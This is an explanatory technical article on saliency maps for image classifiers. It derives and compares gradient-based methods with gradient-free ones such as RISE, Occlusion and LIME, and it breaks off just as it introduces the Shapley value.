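# Gradient-free saliency maps for black-box models and their fair comparison with gradient-based methods

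## What is a saliency map, and what does it take to compute one?

A saliency map is an array of scores that show how much a machine-learning model's output depends on each part of its input. For an image, the parts are usually pixels or small regions, and the map is displayed as a heatmap over the picture. For a text, the parts are words or fragments of words. Researchers use saliency maps, also called attribution maps or sensitivity maps, mainly to find out what a trained model relies on. An image classifier may, for example, learn to recognise a class by a watermark that occurs only in the training pictures of that class. Cai and Wunder (2024) point out in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* that such a model can perform well in the laboratory but mislead its users in practice. Measuring its accuracy on similar test pictures will not reveal the fault, but a saliency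 map can do so by showing the highest scores on the watermark.

Gradient-based methods compute the map from derivatives of the output, i.e. the rates at which it changes when the input values change slightly. Gradient-free methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. They hide parts of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. The literature usually calls gradient-based methods white-box and gradient-free methods black-box, after the access to the model that each requires.

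### The target score

A map always explains a single number, the target score. Suppose that a photograph shows a cat next to a dog, and that a classifier knows only these two classes. Its last layer computes one unbounded number per class, the logit $S_c$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Either the logit or the probability can serve as the target score, and the choice can change the map. For example, if the logits are 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.73. If covering the dog lowers the dog logit to 0 and leaves the cat logit at 3, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.95. A map of the probability will therefore mark the dog as evidence against "cat", while a map of the cat logit will mark it as irrelevant.

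*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which proposed the class saliency map for image networks, uses logits. The paper gives the reason when describing a related technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's score: a class's probability can be raised merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. But someone who wants to know why the model preferred "cat" to "dog" is asking about both logits, and the probability depends on both. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) allows either the logit or the probability, while the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit.

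The target score can be the single number that a regression network outputs, rather than a class score. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this kind of score to study networks that model human judgments of image authenticity.

### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. In a neural network each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A toy network with two inputs is enough to show the steps:

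$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the bracket equals 1, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output is 3. Anyone who can submit an input and read the output can run this computation without knowing the weights 3, 2 and −1.

A backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. Here the output changes by 3 for each unit of change in the ReLU's result. The ReLU has slope 1 because its input was positive. The derivatives are therefore 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 for $x_1$ and 3 × 1 × (−1) = −3 for $x_2$. This calculation requires the weights. It also requires the intermediate values of the forward pass, because the ReLU's slope depends on whether its input was positive. One backward pass yields the derivatives for all inputs, whether there are two or 150,000. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards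 Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the number of passes does not grow with the number of input features. This is why gradient-based and gradient-free methods differ in how much computation they need.

Users often lack the access needed to run a backward pass. A company that offers a model through an interface lets customers send queries and read answers, but it may keep the internals closed for safety and security reasons, as Cai and Wunder observe. Some interfaces return probabilities for every class, some return only a few top scores, and some return only a label, which leaves no target score to track. Compiled models usually don't support a backward pass either, because the software that prepares a network for a phone, a camera or a specialised chip typically keeps only the forward operations, often in low-precision integer arithmetic.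 If the original network still exists, an engineer can differentiate that one instead, but the map then describes the original and not the version in use.

In other cases the derivative exists but is useless. A decision tree that splits on whether an applicant's income exceeds 30,000 gives the same output at 31,000 and at 45,000. Its derivative is zero at both points and undefined at the threshold, although income may decide the outcome. Rounding has the same effect inside a larger system. If a program rounds pixel values before they enter the network, backpropagating through that step gives zero gradients for the original pixels. Engineers can substitute an artificial slope for the true one, but the map then partly reflects the slope they chose. Gradient-free methods avoid these problems because they don't use derivatives. In its overview of methods, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods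 in the Image Domain* (2022) lists the gradient as requiring a differentiable model and perturbation-based methods as working with any model.

### Five gradient-based methods

Five gradient-based methods often serve as baselines in studies of gradient-free ones. Below, $f(x)$ is the target score for input $x$, and $x_i$ is one input value, such as the red component of one pixel.

The plain gradient is the derivative itself:

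$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues justified using derivatives to measure a pixel's importance by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near a given image, the derivatives are the weights of the best linear approximation to the network. They took the absolute values of the derivatives and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. As Ancona and colleagues point out, a map without signs cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

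Multiplying each derivative by the input value gives gradient times input:

$$M_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to measure each feature's contribution to the score, rather than the score's sensitivity to that feature. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the score. For other models, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. If black is encoded as 0, black pixels always score zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

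SmoothGrad starts from the fact that raw gradient maps look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, and proposed to average it over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

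Here $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, added independently to every input value. Sarpong and Commey point out that, with enough samples, this average is the exact gradient of a different model, the original blurred by the noise. This is not true of the common variant that averages absolute values.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients. The method averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

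$$M_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps replaces the integral, and the paper recommends between 20 and 300 steps. With a single step and a reference of zero, the formula becomes gradient times input. The full version is attractive because it satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the whole difference between the two outputs. That difference depends on the reference, however, and a pixel that already equals its reference value scores zero.

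Grad-CAM works on a different level. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, turns the picture into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weight each by the average derivative of the logit with respect to its cells:

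$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, and the ReLU removes the regions that count against the class. For VGG, a widely used network at the time, the result is a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. A map this coarse can show that the cat matters, but it can hardly show which of the cat's stripes matter.

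Grad-CAM uses a late layer, so its backward pass stops there. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) distinguishes it on this ground from methods that carry derivatives all the way back to the input. Grad-CAM still requires that layer's activations and the derivatives of everything above it. It is therefore sometimes called grey-box, but a customer who can only send queries can run neither Grad-CAM nor Integrated Gradients.

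### Gradient saturation

A derivative describes what happens in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and there the function may be flat. Cai and Wunder illustrate the problem with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad f'(x) = f(x)\,\big(1 - f(x)\big)$$

The score depends only on $x$, so any sensible map should give $x$ all the credit. The following values come directly from the formulas, with zero as the reference for Integrated Gradients.

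| $x$ | Score $f(x)$ | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

As the model grows more certain, the plain gradient tends to zero, and so does the gradient multiplied by the input. SmoothGrad has the same problem unless its noise is wide enough to reach the steep part of the curve. At $x = 10$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 still leaves the average derivative below 0.0001. Integrated Gradients includes the steep part because it adds up gradients along the path from a reference to the input. With a reference of 0, it gives the full rise of 0.5. With a reference of −10, it would give almost 1, which is just as correct but measures the change from a different starting point. A gradient-free method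 that replaced $x$ with 0 would also measure a drop of 0.5.

Part of this trouble comes from the choice of target score. With two classes, the softmax probability is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so it flattens whenever the model is confident. Using the logit as the target removes this flat stretch but not those inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output to 0. In Grad-CAM, a flat stretch between the chosen layer and the output can reduce the weights to zero, but one below that layer does no harm because the backward pass stops before reaching it.

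### Faithfulness and plausibility

Different methods return different maps for the same picture, so we need a standard for choosing among them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that authors often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For the classifier that has learned a watermark, a map centred on the watermark is faithful, even though it looks wrong. A map centred on the animal is plausible but unfaithful, which is more dangerous because the user has no reason to suspect it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who mistakes a persuasive explanation of a recidivism prediction for the model's real grounds.

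They therefore conclude that human judgment has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether the map matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the map. The same objection applies to scoring a map by how much of it falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, because the box records where a person thinks the evidence should be. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier may legitimately use context, such as the leaf on which a butterfly sits.

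Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

Smilkov and colleagues concede that the graininess of raw gradient maps could accurately reflect a network that relies on scattered pixels. If so, smoothing makes the map more pleasant to look at but less faithful to the network, and a viewer can't tell from the map alone whether this has happened. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, since any explanation simplifies the model and will misdescribe it on some inputs. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is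 for a particular model, task and range of inputs.

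## How does averaging random masks produce a saliency map?

Hiding one part of a picture shows how the model's score changes without that part, but only while everything else stays visible. *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts at once, at random, and repeats this thousands of times. Each time, it multiplies the picture by a random mask, runs the model on the result and records the target score. It then averages the masks, weighting each by its score. Regions that tended to be visible when the score was high are bright in the average.

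The RISE paper opens with a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, so the network had mistaken that animal for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that its training pictures contained few black sheep. Because the masks do not depend on the class, one set of model runs yields a map for every class, as Sakowicz (2022) points out in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*. Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE scored better than Grad-CAM in their own tests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They also applied RISE to a model that writes captions.

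### From a conditional average to a weighted sum

Let $I$ be the picture, $f$ the target score and $M$ a random mask. For the derivation, every mask value is either 0 (hidden) or 1 (visible). The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so $I \odot M$ is the picture with its hidden pixels set to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected target score given that the pixel is visible:

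$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

An expectation is a sum over all possible masks $m$, each weighted by its probability:

$$S(\lambda) = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M(\lambda) = 1]$$

The definition of conditional probability turns this into

$$S(\lambda) = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, \frac{P[M = m,\ M(\lambda) = 1]}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]}$$

The joint probability in the numerator equals $P[M = m]$ if the mask $m$ shows the pixel, and 0 if it hides the pixel. Since $m(\lambda)$ is 1 in the one case and 0 in the other, the joint probability can be written as $m(\lambda)\,P[M = m]$. The denominator is the same for every mask, so it can move in front of the sum. It equals $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$, because the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. This gives

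$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m]$$

There are far too many masks to try them all. RISE draws $N$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and replaces the sum by an average over them:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(\lambda)\, f(I \odot M_i)$$

Computed for all pixels at once, this is a weighted sum of the masks. The factor $\mathbb{E}[M]$ equals the keep probability $p$, the chance that a given mask cell is left visible. Dividing by it corrects for adding scores to a pixel only from the masks that show it.

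### How RISE makes its masks

The simplest random mask would keep or hide each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels by a coin toss. Petsiuk and colleagues argue against this because slight changes scattered over the pixels can make a network's score jump, and because a good estimate would need more samples when there are $2^{50176}$ possible masks. The number of masks can't be decisive in itself, since the coarse masks that RISE uses still number $2^{49}$, about 560 trillion, and nobody tries more than a tiny fraction of those either. The greater difficulty is that a single pixel hardly changes the score, so its effect is lost in the variation caused by all the others. Such masks would also hide very little. Sakowicz expects a classifier to fill in gaps one pixel wide, so it could use the whole picture even with half of the pixels missing.

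RISE therefore draws a small grid and enlarges it. With the paper's settings, the steps are:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring cell centres with a gradual transition.
3. Cut out a window of 224 × 224 pixels at a random position.

The sizes follow from the picture. It is 224 pixels wide, so seven cells give 32 pixels per cell. The enlarged mask is one cell wider than the picture, (7 + 1) × 32 = 256 pixels, which leaves the window up to 32 pixels of room in each direction. (Seven cells stretched over 256 pixels are really closer to 37 pixels wide, although the paper gives the size as 32.)

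The gradual transitions keep the mask from adding sharp edges to the picture, because such edges can affect a network's prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a network may classify an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. But the transitions also leave many pixels dimmed rather than hidden. In a small check, Sakowicz dimmed 50 whole ImageNet pictures, and for 90% of them, 40% of the original brightness was enough to return the correct class to first place. The formula counts a pixel with a mask value of 0.4 as mostly hidden, although the model may still be able to use most of the information in it.

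Fractional mask values also change what $S$ means. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that one must ignore the enlargement to treat $S$ as the mean score over masks that include the pixel. With the real masks, $S$ is a mean over all masks, each weighted by how much of the pixel it lets through. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value in every mask, so they get nearly the same importance. The map therefore looks smooth and cannot show details much smaller than a cell.

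The random window moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask. Without it, according to Sakowicz, the grid lines remain visible in the saliency map even when the masks are smooth. Fixed boundaries do more harm where they cut through an object. Sakowicz showed this with a picture of several goldfish, using irregular cells placed by hand. At first each fish had its own cell, and one fish scored highest. Adding a boundary through that fish lowered its score, so another fish scored highest, although neither the picture nor the classifier had changed. Random shifts reduce this effect, which Sakowicz calls feature slicing, because few masks cut the object in the same place.

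### A worked example with four regions

A picture with only four regions, A to D, has 16 possible masks, few enough to compute the exact map by hand. Let $a$ be 1 if region A is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $b$ do the same for B. Suppose that the target score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2ab$$

Region A might be a dog's head, which adds 0.6 by itself. B might be the body, which adds another 0.2, but only together with the head. C and D are background and have no effect.

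At $p = 0.5$ all 16 masks are equally likely. Eight of them hide A and score 0.1. Four show A without B and score 0.7, and four show both and score 0.9. The mean score is 7.2 / 16 = 0.45. To find the importance of A, we add up the scores of the eight masks that show it and divide by $N \cdot p = 8$, which gives 6.4 / 8 = 0.80. For B, the importance is (4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.50. For C and D, it is 3.6 / 8 = 0.45 each.

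| Region | Importance (mean score when visible) | Mean score when hidden | Difference | Importance minus overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

An irrelevant region therefore gets the mean score, not zero. The raw values make B look more than half as important as A, but its effect is only a seventh as large.

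### Subtracting the mean score

Subtracting the overall mean from the map removes the offset and shows what the method measures:

$$S(\lambda) - \mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f \cdot M(\lambda)]}{p} - \mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f \cdot M(\lambda)] - p\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{p} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, M(\lambda))}{p}$$

The covariance is positive if the score tends to be above average when the pixel is visible, negative if it tends to be below average, and zero if visibility makes no difference. This also holds for fractional masks, because interpolation keeps the average mask value at $p$ at every pixel.

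For binary masks the result can be taken one step further. The overall mean is a mixture of the mean with the region visible and the mean with it hidden, in the proportions $p$ and $1 - p$. Inserting this mixture for $\mathbb{E}[f]$ gives

$$S(\lambda) - \mathbb{E}[f] = (1 - p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid M(\lambda) = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid M(\lambda) = 0]\Big)$$

Because RISE draws the cells independently, the large bracket is the average change in the score from revealing the region, taken over the random states of the other regions. The factor $1 - p$ is the same for every region, so this average effect determines their ranking.

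At $p = 0.5$ every combination of the other regions is equally likely, and the average effect is then a quantity that game theorists know as the Banzhaf value. They use it to measure how much a player, for instance a party in a parliament, contributes to the coalitions it might join. Here the $d$ regions are the players. If $D$ is the set of all regions and $u(T)$ is the target score when only the regions in the set $T$ are visible, the Banzhaf value of region $i$ is

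$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big(u(T \cup \{i\}) - u(T)\big)$$

For region B in the example, the sum runs over the eight subsets of A, C and D. Adding B raises the score by 0.2 for each of the four subsets that contain A and doesn't change it for the other four, so B's Banzhaf value is 0.1. This is the difference shown in the table, and B's importance after subtracting the mean is half of it, 0.05.

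Covert and colleagues note that RISE is related to the Banzhaf value but ignores the scores of masks that hide the region. Its raw values can therefore be nonzero for a region that never changes the model's score, which violates an axiom that the Banzhaf value satisfies. Subtracting the mean score fixes this without running the model again.

Averaging random masks does not guarantee completeness, the property that makes Integrated Gradients attractive. In the example, the differences do add up to 0.8, the score of the whole picture minus that of the empty one. But if a score rises from 0 to 1 only when three regions are all visible, each region has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and the total is 3/4 instead of 1.

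Subtracting a constant changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor a heatmap whose colours run from the lowest value to the highest, but it does help in reading the heatmap. A region that counts against the class lies below the mean. If the image contains such a region, it takes the darkest colour and the neutral background takes one from the middle of the scale, so the background can look moderately important even though the model doesn't use it.

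### What the user chooses

The user has to choose the number of masks, the grid, the keep probability, the replacement value and the target score. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but their 2018 paper gives little justification for its settings. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) varied several of them on ResNet-50 in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*. Sakowicz later tested many more combinations, though mostly on two pictures.

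A finer grid can show finer detail. In two examples from Brunke and colleagues, a 7 × 7 grid produced more distinct peaks on the individual dogs than a 3 × 3 grid. But a small cell changes the score less and rarely shows a whole object by itself. Sakowicz found that maps from grids coarser than about 6 × 6 settled quickly but were imprecise, while grids finer than 12 × 12 gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000.

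The keep probability $p$ determines how much of the rest of the image is visible when a given region is visible. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on a picture of several goldfish, with 32,768 masks each time. The three maps differed at $p = 0.5$ but agreed at $p = 0.1$. They think the maps probably differed at $p = 0.5$ because at least one fish is almost always visible when half of the picture is, so the score stays high whatever the mask hides.

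A small calculation supports this. Suppose five fish occupy five regions and the score is 1 if any fish is visible and 0 otherwise. Revealing one fish then changes the score only if the other four are hidden, which has probability $0.5^4$, or 0.06, at $p = 0.5$ and $0.9^4$, or 0.66, at $p = 0.1$. Every fish gets an importance of 1 in both cases. The background gets 0.97 at $p = 0.5$, nearly indistinguishable from the fish, and 0.41 at $p = 0.1$.

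Low values of $p$ fail in the opposite situation, when the model needs to see several parts of an object together. If it needs five, revealing one part matters only when the other four are already visible. The probability of that is $p^4$, which is 0.06 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.1$. On a coarse grid, a low $p$ also wastes model runs. With 3 × 3 cells and $p = 0.1$, almost four masks in ten hide the entire picture, though this practically never happens with the paper's own settings. The best value of $p$ depends on how the model combines evidence, which is what the user is trying to find out.

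High values of $p$ weaken the contrast. Sakowicz gradually raised $p$ on a picture of a dog and a cat and found that the saliency of an irrelevant cell moved closer to that of the cell with the dog, an effect the thesis calls saliency misattribution. Sakowicz expects the effect to diminish as the number of masks grows. In the four-region example, however, the exact values at $p = 0.9$ are 0.88 for A and 0.80 for C and D. This part of the effect comes from the mean score, so adding masks will not remove it. Subtracting the mean will, but it leaves only 0.08 for A, compared with 0.35 at $p = 0.5$, and random errors can easily hide such a small difference.

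The replacement value is what the model receives in place of a hidden part. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the masking as dimming pixels down to zero, which suggests black. But before a picture enters ResNet-50, a preprocessing step subtracts the average colour of the training pictures from each pixel. As Brunke and colleagues explain, RISE applies its masks after this step. Zero then stands for the average colour, a dull middle tone, and black would be a negative number. To try other replacements, they blend the picture $X$ with a second picture $A$:

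$$\Phi = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot A$$

They replaced masked pixels with black, grey, white, a strongly blurred copy of the picture, or a value of zero after preprocessing. They kept only pictures for which repeated runs gave nearly the same map, so random error can hardly explain the differences they found. In one picture, changing the replacement changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one replacement and its feet with another.

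Partly for this reason, Brunke and colleagues advise against using the current methods of this kind in practice. Their four published examples are all pictures for which the maps differed, so they show that the choice of replacement can matter but not how often it does. There is no reason to expect the maps to agree, since a map made with grey measures the effect of painting a region grey, while a map made with blur measures the effect of removing its detail. Any fixed colour also has the same blind spot as gradient times input, because hiding a region that already has the replacement colour cannot change the score.

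Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability of the class as the target score, so rival classes influence the map. Using the logit instead would avoid this competition. Sakowicz shows its effect in a photograph of a bull mastiff, a short-faced breed of dog. At a high keep probability, the map had a hollow over the eyes and snout, where one would expect a peak. Sakowicz traced the hollow to the softmax, since the same features also raise the probabilities of "pug" and "Shih-Tzu". The hollow did not appear at low keep probabilities. This may be because any sign of a dog raises the score when little of the dog is visible, whereas the features that distinguish breeds matter when most of it is visible.

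The scale of the target score matters even without rival classes. Covert and colleagues note that methods of this family can use the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, in place of the probability $P$. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.59 are both changes of 0.09 in probability, but in log-odds the first is a change of 2.4 and the second a change of 0.4. RISE averages over many heavily masked images with low probabilities, so using log-odds gives much more weight to faint evidence in those images and can change which region ranks highest.

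### Where the maps go wrong

Petsiuk and colleagues publish several of their failures. In some pictures, the map marks the important features but also shows patches of high importance scattered over the background. They attribute this partly to the limited number of masks. Such patches can arise because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, not by the actual number. With 8,000 masks and $p = 0.5$, a cell is visible in 4,000 masks on average, but the actual count typically differs by about 45. A cell that happens to be visible 1% more often gets a score about 1% higher, even if it is irrelevant. When the mean score is high and the real differences between regions are small, as with the five goldfish, errors of this size are enough to produce patches.

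Noise was also common when a picture contained objects of different sizes. The paper doesn't analyse why, but the reason may be that all the masks use the same grid, with cells about 37 pixels wide. One cell can hide a distant bird completely but only the beak of a near one, which remains recognisable until several cells are hidden together. A different grid would suit one of the birds better and the other worse.

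Brunke and colleagues found no sign of a correlation between object size and the grid at which a map became stable, so their results don't support choosing the grid to match the object's size. They also found that, for some images, several settings each gave a different stable map. Repeating the run with new masks can show that a map is stable, but it doesn't help the user choose between stable maps.

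## What other methods use only the model's outputs?

RISE is one of many methods that hide parts of an input and compare the outputs. Covert and colleagues examined 26 of them and found that three choices specify each one: how the method removes parts of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. Because each choice can be changed independently of the other two, they were able to build more than 60 new methods. Some of the 26 need more than the model's outputs, such as those that retrain the model without the missing feature, but the same three choices describe the gradient-free methods.

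### Removal, behaviour and summary

A classifier expects a complete picture, so a method has to put something in place of the parts it removes. Let $S$ be the set of visible regions, $x_S$ their content and $F(x_S)$ the score that the method assigns to having only these regions. The simplest approach fills the rest with a fixed value $r$:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r)$$

Occlusion and RISE use zero, and LIME uses a value of the user's choice, such as grey. Other methods blur the hidden part. Covert and colleagues object that a blurred picture still depends on the pixels it is supposed to lack, and that blurring does not remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. KernelSHAP in its standard form fills the gap with content from other examples in the data and averages the resulting scores:

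$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ is the random content of the hidden regions. This filling takes no account of the visible part, so a dog's head may end up on a ship. The conditional approach uses only fillings that fit what is visible:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Covert and colleagues favour the conditional approach because it is the only one consistent with both the rules of probability and the distribution of the data. Suppose the strip below a dog is hidden, and among pictures with the same visible part, three out of four have grass there and the rest have sand. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with grass and 0.5 with sand, the probability without the strip should be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Filling the strip with grey instead could give any value. Filling it with the average value gives the right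 answer if the regions are independent and the model is linear, but Covert and colleagues concede that these conditions rarely hold.

Nobody knows the true distribution of pictures, so a second model has to generate the fillings, and its mistakes affect the map. The conditional approach can also give credit to regions that the classifier ignores, which is a fault for someone who wants to know what the classifier uses. If a classifier uses only the dog's head, revealing the body makes the fillings more likely to include a dog's head, so the average score rises and the body gets some of the credit.

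The behaviour is usually the prediction, $u(S) = F(x_S)$, as it is in all the methods below. A method could instead use the model's error, $u(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y)$, where $\ell$ is a loss function and $y$ the correct label. For example, if a classifier labels a picture of a fox "dog", a map of the "dog" score shows which regions led to that label, while a map of the loss shows which regions moved the model towards or away from "fox".

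The methods differ most in how they summarize the scores. A picture with $d$ regions has $2^d$ subsets of regions, each with its own score, but the user wants only $d$ numbers. Sarpong and Commey use a longer list of five choices because their survey also covers gradient-based methods. Two of these, the path of integration and the rule for passing scores back through the layers, do not apply to methods that only mask the input.

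### Occlusion

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) set out to test whether a classifier really locates the object or just uses its surroundings. The experiment covered different portions of the picture with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. Written as a formula, the score of region $i$ is what the target score loses when only that region is missing:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

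$D$ is again the set of all regions. The method runs the model once on the whole picture and once for each region. A region with a positive value is evidence for the class, and one with a negative value is evidence against it, often because the region belongs to a rival class.

The user has to choose the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares between 10 and 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good compromise between sharp detail and a smooth appearance. This is a judgment about how the maps look, and a different size may best reflect the network.

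The four-region picture from the RISE example has the target score $f = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2ab$. The whole picture scores 0.9. Hiding region A lowers the score to 0.1, and hiding region B lowers it to 0.7, so Occlusion gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. C and D get exactly zero. The values add up to 1.0, although the whole picture scores only 0.8 more than the empty one. The extra 0.2 appears because hiding either A or B removes the $0.2ab$ term, so Occlusion counts that term twice.

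Occlusion fails more seriously when several parts carry the same evidence. In the goldfish example, the score is 1 as long as any of the five fish is visible. Hiding one fish doesn't change the score, so all five get zero and the map is blank. Covert and colleagues warn of this problem for correlated features in general. But Occlusion is the only method here that always leaves the rest of the picture intact, so the model receives inputs close to the original.

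### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model by a much simpler one that only has to be right near a single input. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for classifiers of any kind. For a picture, the steps are:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, i.e. connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Hide random sets of superpixels and run the model on each masked picture.
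3. Give each masked picture a weight, which is higher the closer the picture is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the target score from the superpixels that are visible. The coefficient of a superpixel is its score in the map.

With unlimited samples, the fit solves

$$\min_{b}\ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\big(u(S) - g(S)\big)^2 + \Omega(b), \qquad g(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i$$

Here $b$ stands for the coefficients, $g(S)$ for the linear model's prediction and $\pi(S)$ for the weight of a masked picture. $\Omega$ is a penalty on the coefficients, often the sum of their absolute values, which sets small ones to zero and keeps the explanation short.

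A linear model cannot represent the term $0.2ab$ in the four-region example, so the fit splits it between A and B, and the weights determine how. If all 16 masked pictures count equally and there is no penalty, the coefficients are 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. If each additional hidden region divides the weight by three, they are 0.75 and 0.15. The more the weights concentrate on nearly complete pictures, the closer the coefficients come to Occlusion's 0.8 and 0.2. The coefficients therefore depend on what counts as "near" the input, and the user has little basis for choosing it.

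The choice of superpixels also matters, because they follow the picture's colours and may not match the parts that the network uses. LIME keeps the same superpixel boundaries in every mask, so it lacks the protection that RISE gets from shifting its grid. The masks are also random, which makes the coefficients uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook this uncertainty.

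### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is another answer from game theory to the question of how to share out a joint result. Imagine revealing the regions of an empty picture one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each region adds to the score when its turn comes. The Shapley value of a region is the average of what it adds, taken over all orders. In the notation used for the Banzhaf value, it is

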